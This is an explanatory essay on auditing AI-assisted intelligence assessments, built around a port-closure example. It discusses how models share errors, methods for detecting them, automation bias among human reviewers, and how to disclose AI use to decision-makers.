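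A simpler check uses the same data to calculate the share of unanimous answers that were right. If the three inputs agreed on 142 questions and were right on 125 of them, that share is 88%. This figure applies directly to the port if "yes" and "no" were about equally common among the true answers.

Each model should get separate documents in the test, as in the port case. If they all read the same notice, β will include the notice's errors, and the analysts will correct for the shared source twice.

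Model fees are a small part of the cost. Chen spent about $111 on the main measurements with 67 models, but finding 200 suitable questions, reconstructing the documents available at the time and checking the answers could take people weeks. The result also may not apply to a new subject or an updated model.

### Known-answer questions in daily work

An agency can also insert questions with known answers into its ordinary work. For example, an old harbour notice with a new date could go through the same search, translation, summary and forecast as a real one. This tests the whole system as people use it, including prompts and search settings that a separate test might leave out. If several models, working independently, all read the notice and wrongly report that the harbour is closed, the analysts have found a shared error.

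*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) uses a formula for finding faulty test items that also works here. To have a probability C of seeing at least one failure that happens at rate p, an agency needs

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

questions. Translator T confused "restricted" with "closed" in 4.5% of its test notices. It would take 66 planted notices to have a 95% chance of seeing that mistake at least once, or 33 working days at two a day. For a mistake that happens 1% of the time, it would take 299. The method is therefore good at finding common faults but slow at finding rare ones, and it can only find faults that the planted questions happen to trigger.

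A wrong answer key can hide a shared error. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), an outside check found that the official answer to one question was off by 30.7%, the difference between a half-life and a mean lifetime. Until the researchers rewrote the question to ask for the mean lifetime, any model that made the same confusion would have received full marks.

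Planted notices also need a tag that lets software remove them before anyone writes the assessment. Otherwise the test could create a false report of a closed port.

### Reruns

Reruns are most useful when the analyst changes one thing at a time. The best rerun for finding a belief from training is to remove the documents and ask each model whether the port will close, giving only the port's name and the dates. If all four answer yes, their agreement in the assessment may have little to do with the evidence. Bara used a similar check, asking the model to estimate the invented companies' revenue from their names alone. The estimates correlated only weakly with the true figures (0.165), so the model was not relying on prior knowledge of the answers.

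This rerun would miss a shared misreading that appears only when a particular word is present. An analyst can look for one by editing the document, for example so that a port notice uses the word "restricted" but also states that cargo ships may enter as usual. If several models still answer that the port will close to cargo ships, they are probably misreading the notice in the same way.

Running the same documents through another model tests whether the answer depends on the choice of model. If the answer changes, somebody should read the documents. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one, because models share mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that confident errors recurred across providers more often than chance would predict.

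The analyst can also keep the same model and give it different sources. If Model P answers yes from ship movements but no from that week's customs records, the evidence conflicts, which the six matching yes answers had hidden.

### Pairs of opposite claims

Analysts can use the paired-claim check from Gorbett and colleagues without knowing the correct answer. In the port case, they would ask each model separately about "the port will close to cargo ships by July 3" and "the port will not close to cargo ships by July 3". If two models each accept both claims, the analysts know before July 3 that the models share an error.

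In the example with 100 pairs, the check found six of the ten shared errors and missed the four that produced no shared contradiction. The port analysts could easily face an error like those four. If every model misreads "restricted" as "closed", every model will accept the claim that the port will close and reject the claim that it won't. The check will find nothing because those answers don't contradict each other.

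Gorbett and colleagues tested the check on 15 open-weight models with four sets of paired claims. It detected 71–98% of the false agreements in the models' answers, depending on the set. But the models tended to answer yes too readily, which produces many contradictions. After a correction for this, the check detected 30–78%.

On three of the sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false after the same correction. Without an answer key, the check could prove only that 2% to 11% were false. These figures are medians across pairs of models.

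A clean result is therefore only weak evidence against a shared error, especially with models that rarely contradict themselves. The check also doubles the number of questions, and someone has to make sure that the statements in each pair are opposites. "The port will restrict cargo ships" and "the port will restrict ferries" could both be true, so two models that correctly accepted both would appear to share an error.

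### Costs and blind spots

| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage graph | Keeping complete records at every step | Uncredited copying and beliefs from training |
| Graded past questions | Finding and marking a few hundred old cases | Errors on new subjects and mistakes in the answer key |
| Known-answer questions | Weeks of planting, tagging and removing them | Rare errors and anything the questions don't trigger |
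| Rerun without documents | A few minutes | Shared misreadings of the documents |
| Rerun with another model | A few minutes | Errors that the new model shares |
| Paired claims | Twice as many questions | Shared errors that are consistent |

An agency that can run only one test of its models should probably choose graded past questions, because they provide an estimate of β for the calculation. Known-answer questions can do the same once enough have accumulated. The reruns and the paired claims take little effort and can find a problem in a particular assessment, but passing them doesn't justify going back to 98.5%.

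### An audit of the port assessment

A short audit could go like this:

1. Trace every input back to its earliest recorded source, and count each source once. Don't count an input of unknown origin as separate support.
2. Look for missing links between the remaining sources. Compare their names, numbers and quotations, and ask the news outlet where it got the story.
3. List the models, prompts and retrieved pages that appear behind more than one source.
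4. Ask each model the question without documents. Then give the documents back and ask about the claim and its opposite separately.
5. Find the latest estimate of β for these models on similar questions, and calculate the likelihood at both ends of its interval.
6. Have a person read the original document that would change the answer most.

If the audit exposes a fault in a model or document, the analysts can follow the graph forwards to find other assessments that used it.

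A measured β belongs in the likelihood, which is how 98.5% became 88%. Analytic confidence should fall when the audit shows that the evidence is narrow or that nobody knows how far the models share errors. The following results are good reasons to lower it:

- Most of the inputs lead to one source.
- An important input has no recorded source, or its trail ends at an earlier AI output.
- Several models give the same answer without the documents.
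- Two or more models accept both a claim and its opposite.
- There is no recent estimate of β for similar questions, or its interval is wide enough to change the official term for the likelihood.

In this version of the port example, the interval of 84–92% lies entirely within "very likely", so the uncertainty about β does not change the term. The dependence on one news report is a better reason for caution. If the other checks found nothing, the analysts might write:

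> The port will very likely (80–95%) close to cargo ships by July 3. We have only moderate confidence in this judgment because four of our six AI inputs depend on one news report. Ship movements and the dock union's announcements also point to a closure, but the models that analysed them may share errors.

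## Do analysts and decision-makers notice the errors that remain?

A warning that the models behind an assessment may share errors helps a decision-maker only if someone reads and acts on it. In experiments, most people never look at the citations under an AI answer, and they correct fewer of a model's mistakes when correcting takes more work. Senior British officials were much stricter about AI than these results suggest when researchers were observing them, but they may be less strict otherwise.

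### What senior officials wanted to know

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied how to present AI-based intelligence to the people who act on it. They did the study for the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, and it was commissioned by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes all-source assessments for the government. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional threat to an election, partly on the basis of output from an invented AI system.

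The officials questioned the AI material much more closely than they usually question other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They would use its output to start an investigation, but not as the only grounds for high-stakes action. They trusted it more when non-AI sources agreed.

This last preference is sensible but easy to satisfy by accident. In the port example, the harbour master's notice is a non-AI source, but it will always agree with an accurate AI summary of itself. An official who hears that a notice supports the AI finding should ask whether that notice was part of the model's input.

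The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who knew most led the discussion, which shut others out of parts of it. One participant admitted to knowing very little about AI and said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

This was one exercise with 16 people, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when they know someone is watching. The officials also knew that the material came from AI, whereas the report about the Chinese ship's cargo looked like any other intelligence report. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes more familiar, which could happen whether or not the systems are reliable enough to justify it.

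The study's first recommendation was that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which sets standards for British analysts, issue new guidance. The guidance would give analysts standard terms for describing AI's limitations and a threshold for telling decision-makers that AI had contributed to an assessment. The study also recommended training, short optional briefings before high-stakes meetings, and a formal accreditation programme for AI systems.

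In the government's announcement of April 23, 2024, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised to "carefully consider the findings". The announcement also refers to an existing framework for using generative AI across government. Neither the promise nor the framework provides the specialised guidance that the study recommended.

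### Who looks at the citations?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the links were taken at random from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw its web address only if they moved the mouse over it.

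Participants looked at a source's address for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 114 never looked at an address. Participants probably compared even fewer answers with a source, because reading a page takes much more work than seeing its address.

Citations still increased trust, and one citation did so about as much as five. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, even though they could not tell the citations apart without using the mouse. Those who had found one irrelevant address may have become suspicious of the rest. Answers with random citations that participants had looked at scored slightly lower on average than answers without citations (7.55 compared with 7.73), but the difference was not statistically significant.

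In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed answers from Google's AI search to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. References made participants trust the answers more and feel more willing to share them, and invented or broken links had as much effect as valid ones. The effect varied by subject and was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions.

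Confidence labels, by contrast, lowered trust. Li and Aral highlighted text in orange where the AI had low confidence and in green where it had high confidence. Trust fell when participants saw both colours, and fell further when they saw only orange. Explaining how AI search works did not change trust on average.

Both experiments measured trust, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. But if valid and invalid references raise trust equally, readers can't tell whether an answer is right just by seeing that it has a reference, and someone has to open the reference to check. References did lead participants to click more and spend longer on the results, so they may prompt some checking. Intelligence analysts have more training and more at stake than these participants, and may check more often.

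Ten careful readers can miss a bad citation if each chooses separately what to check. Suppose an assessment has 40 citations, two of which are bad, and each reader checks four at random. One reader has a 19% chance of finding at least one bad citation. Ten readers together have an 88% chance of finding at least one, but only a 42% chance of finding both. If they divide the list so that each takes a different four, they will check all 40 with the same total effort.

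### Do people correct a model's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested it with 2,784 people who reviewed AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports, much like the extraction step in the port example. Participants were less likely to correct the AI when doing so took extra effort. Common performance incentives made no difference.

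The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the same experiment and adds that people with more favourable attitudes towards AI corrected fewer of its errors. It also notes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

The design of the review software may therefore matter more than a reminder to be careful. If reviewers can approve a claim with one click but must fill in a form to correct it, more errors are likely to get through. Showing the source sentence "berth 3 closed on the 14th" beside the extracted "port closed, 14th", with both fields editable, would make the mistake easier to notice and fix.

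An organisation can measure how often AI turns a correct judgment into a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, participants made one estimate from a tissue sample alone and a second with an AI prediction. The study calculated the share of all AI-assisted estimates in which a participant changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing a wrong prediction.

Dividing by all claims can make the problem look small. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 AI claims, of which 100 are wrong. They would have caught 80 of those errors on their own, but they accept 20 of the 80 after seeing the AI's version. That is 2% of all claims, but 25% of the errors they would have caught on their own. An agency that wants to know how good its reviewers are should use the second figure.

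People also ignore good advice from AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues in which doctors worked with GPT-4. In the first, GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although it did well alone. In the second, which tested decisions about patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they did not necessarily do better than the model alone. Some doctors probably overruled the model when it was right.

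Asking the model to explain its answers may not help reviewers decide when to overrule it. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though a fair number of the explanations contained errors.

### Is a reviewer who has read the draft an independent check?

A reviewer who has read the AI draft is only partly independent of it. Suppose a model predicts that the port will close and is as reliable as the earlier inputs. It predicts closure in 80% of cases where the port closes and 20% of cases where it stays open. A human reviewer is equally reliable and has separate evidence. If the reviewer also predicts closure without seeing the draft, the odds of closure rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%.

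Now suppose the reviewer sees the model's yes first, and this changes half of the reviewer's noes to yeses. The reviewer then says yes in 90% of closures and in 60% of cases where the port stays open. The reviewer's agreement multiplies the odds of closure by 1.5 (0.9/0.6) instead of 4, so the probability of closure is 86%.

A reviewer who has read the draft objects in 10% of closures and 40% of cases where the port stays open. That is the same 1 to 4 ratio as for a reviewer who hasn't read it, so an objection still lowers the probability of closure to 50%. A reviewer's approval of an AI draft is therefore weak evidence, but an objection deserves as much attention as one from somebody who never saw the draft.

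The assumption that half of the noes change is only an example, but an agency can measure its own reviewers. *Stuck on Suggestions* calculates how far people move towards the AI:

R = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

Here "own" is the analyst's estimate before seeing the AI's. If an analyst first puts the chance of closure at 40%, sees the AI's 80% and settles on 70%, R is 30/(10 + 30), or 0.75. An R of 0 means the analyst did not move, and an R of 1 means the analyst adopted the AI's number. A high R is fine when the AI is right, but it would be worrying if R were just as high on the questions the AI got wrong.

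Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's output keeps that judgment independent, but it is less clear whether this makes the final answer more accurate. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion for doctors. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, even when doctors saw the AI's opinion first. Again, doctors working with the AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

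A person and an AI model can give better answers together even as their judgments become less independent. For example, a doctor who copies an excellent model will diagnose well but catch none of its errors. If the agency wants only the best single answer, it may not matter much whether the reviewer makes a judgment before or after seeing the model's answer. But if the agency wants to count the reviewer as a second source of evidence, the reviewer has to judge before seeing it.

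Analysts who judge first also have to work from the original material, not from an AI translation of it. Doing this properly for every sentence would be slow, so an agency could limit it to key judgments. One analyst would read the original notice and write down the dates, the berths affected and a probability before opening the draft.

### The argument in *Studies in Intelligence*

A reviewer can also miss what an AI draft leaves out. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI influences analysis before anyone reaches a conclusion, by shaping how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider. Suppose a model's outline for the port assessment covers whether the port will close, for how long, and how this would affect fuel supplies. Analysts may then spend a week on those three questions without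 asking whether tankers could use another port, and a reviewer who checks every sentence and citation may find no errors.

Pfaff, who teaches at National Intelligence University, also worries that analysts short of time will accept AI text uncritically and that junior analysts will learn less from working through problems with mentors. If that happens, an agency could gradually lose the people most likely to notice a model's mistakes. Pfaff suggests marking what AI contributed, protecting formal dissent, and using several models alongside human judgment to avoid converging on one answer, among other measures. Using several models would help less than it seems to, because the models share many errors.

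The essay argues for these claims but does not test them. Its claim that AI cannot think rests partly on language models' outputs about themselves, which are poor evidence. But the point about framing doesn't depend on that claim. A model that reasons well could influence analysts more, because they would have better reason to follow it.

*Judgment Under Tempo*, by Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, focuses more on speed. Edmondson argues that digital platforms reward fast, easily readable work and gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, though these pressures rarely cause an immediate error. If that is right, an agency could be losing its ability to handle difficult cases even if it counts the mistakes in this month's reports and finds no increase.

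Others think moving too slowly is the greater danger. Schlickenmaier, in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warns that without radical change the intelligence community may become obsolete before it notices. Hughes and colleagues say that analysts who don't use AI may miss important patterns in the growing volume of data, but that checking AI output by hand can use up the time the AI saved.

The time spent checking an assessment should depend on what happens if it is wrong. A daily press summary can go out after a quick look, but a judgment that might send armed personnel onto a ship should wait until somebody has read the underlying intelligence. Officials stopped the boarding in the spring by reading it.

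Martin describes intelligence as delegation, which suggests that the intelligence service should do this checking. Decision-makers would be an odd choice to find errors that the service missed. The service can use a caveat to show a minister how much to rely on a judgment, but not to pass on the job of checking a translation.

Some policymakers may have to do that job anyway. The Cipher Brief reports that AI platforms are beginning to let them interact with intelligence directly, so that intelligence becomes "the environment in which they decide". A policymaker who asks a chatbot about the port gets an answer faster, but no analyst has compared it with the notice.

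### AI as the reviewer

AI can also check what people write. Officials and analysts told Hughes and colleagues that it could challenge assessments, offer alternative views, flag oddities in a source's reporting and estimate how accurate past key judgments had been. Hughes and colleagues also cite decades of research in which statistical tools reliably improved human decisions.

Automated checks look well suited to catching some of the human errors described earlier. Software can instantly tell that July 7, 2000 was not a Wednesday, which would have raised doubts about the forged Niger documents months earlier. A model with access to West Midlands Police's draft and the official Dutch reports could probably have detected that the draft reversed who ended up in the water. People had the documents in both cases, but nobody made these checks in time.

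An imperfect AI reviewer can still save a lot of work. Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, five of them wrong, and the reviewer flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones. It will flag about 14 claims, four of them wrong. An analyst can check 14 claims against their sources in an afternoon, but might only skim all 100.

The fifth error remains, and the analyst now has a reason to overlook it because the model did not flag it. Checking a few unflagged claims at random would help show how much the model misses. It would also help if the reviewing model quoted the passage that supports or contradicts each claim, since "correct" or "incorrect" alone gives the analyst nothing to examine.

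AI models share many errors, so an AI reviewer is likely to be most useful for checking human work, where its errors overlap less with the author's.

### How much should readers be told?

Most participants in the Turing Institute study thought a finished assessment usually needs to state only that AI was used. The analyst who wrote it remains responsible for judging the model's error rates and allowing for them. One interviewee went further and thought that a report "has gone wrong" if it takes any skill to interpret.

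A general label saying that AI was used may cast doubt on accurate and inaccurate sentences alike. In Li and Aral's experiment, people trusted the same information less when they believed AI had produced it, although this result did not hold up in one of the statistical checks. Readers will also have little reason to notice the label once every assessment carries it.

Long disclosures, by contrast, can go unread or mislead the people who do read them. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* warns that analytic standards can become a "performative" exercise, and three pages of model settings that nobody reads would be an example. One official interviewed by Hughes and colleagues worried that describing a tool at length would make decision-makers give it too much weight.

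Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered approach, with a plain assessment for everyone and technical details on request. They also suggest reducing a model's technical measurements to two, accuracy and historical consistency, and combining these into one rating of "statistical confidence". Analysts would use this rating when choosing their probability and confidence terms, and readers would not need to see the measurements behind it. A single rating is easier to use, but it could be too high for a model that makes the same mistake every time, because consistency raises the rating.

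For the port, that means the warning about the missing annex. An agency could test how much the warning's position matters by giving two groups of officials the same assessment, with the warning in the main text for one group and only in the technical details for the other. It could then count how many in each group ask for the annex before they act.
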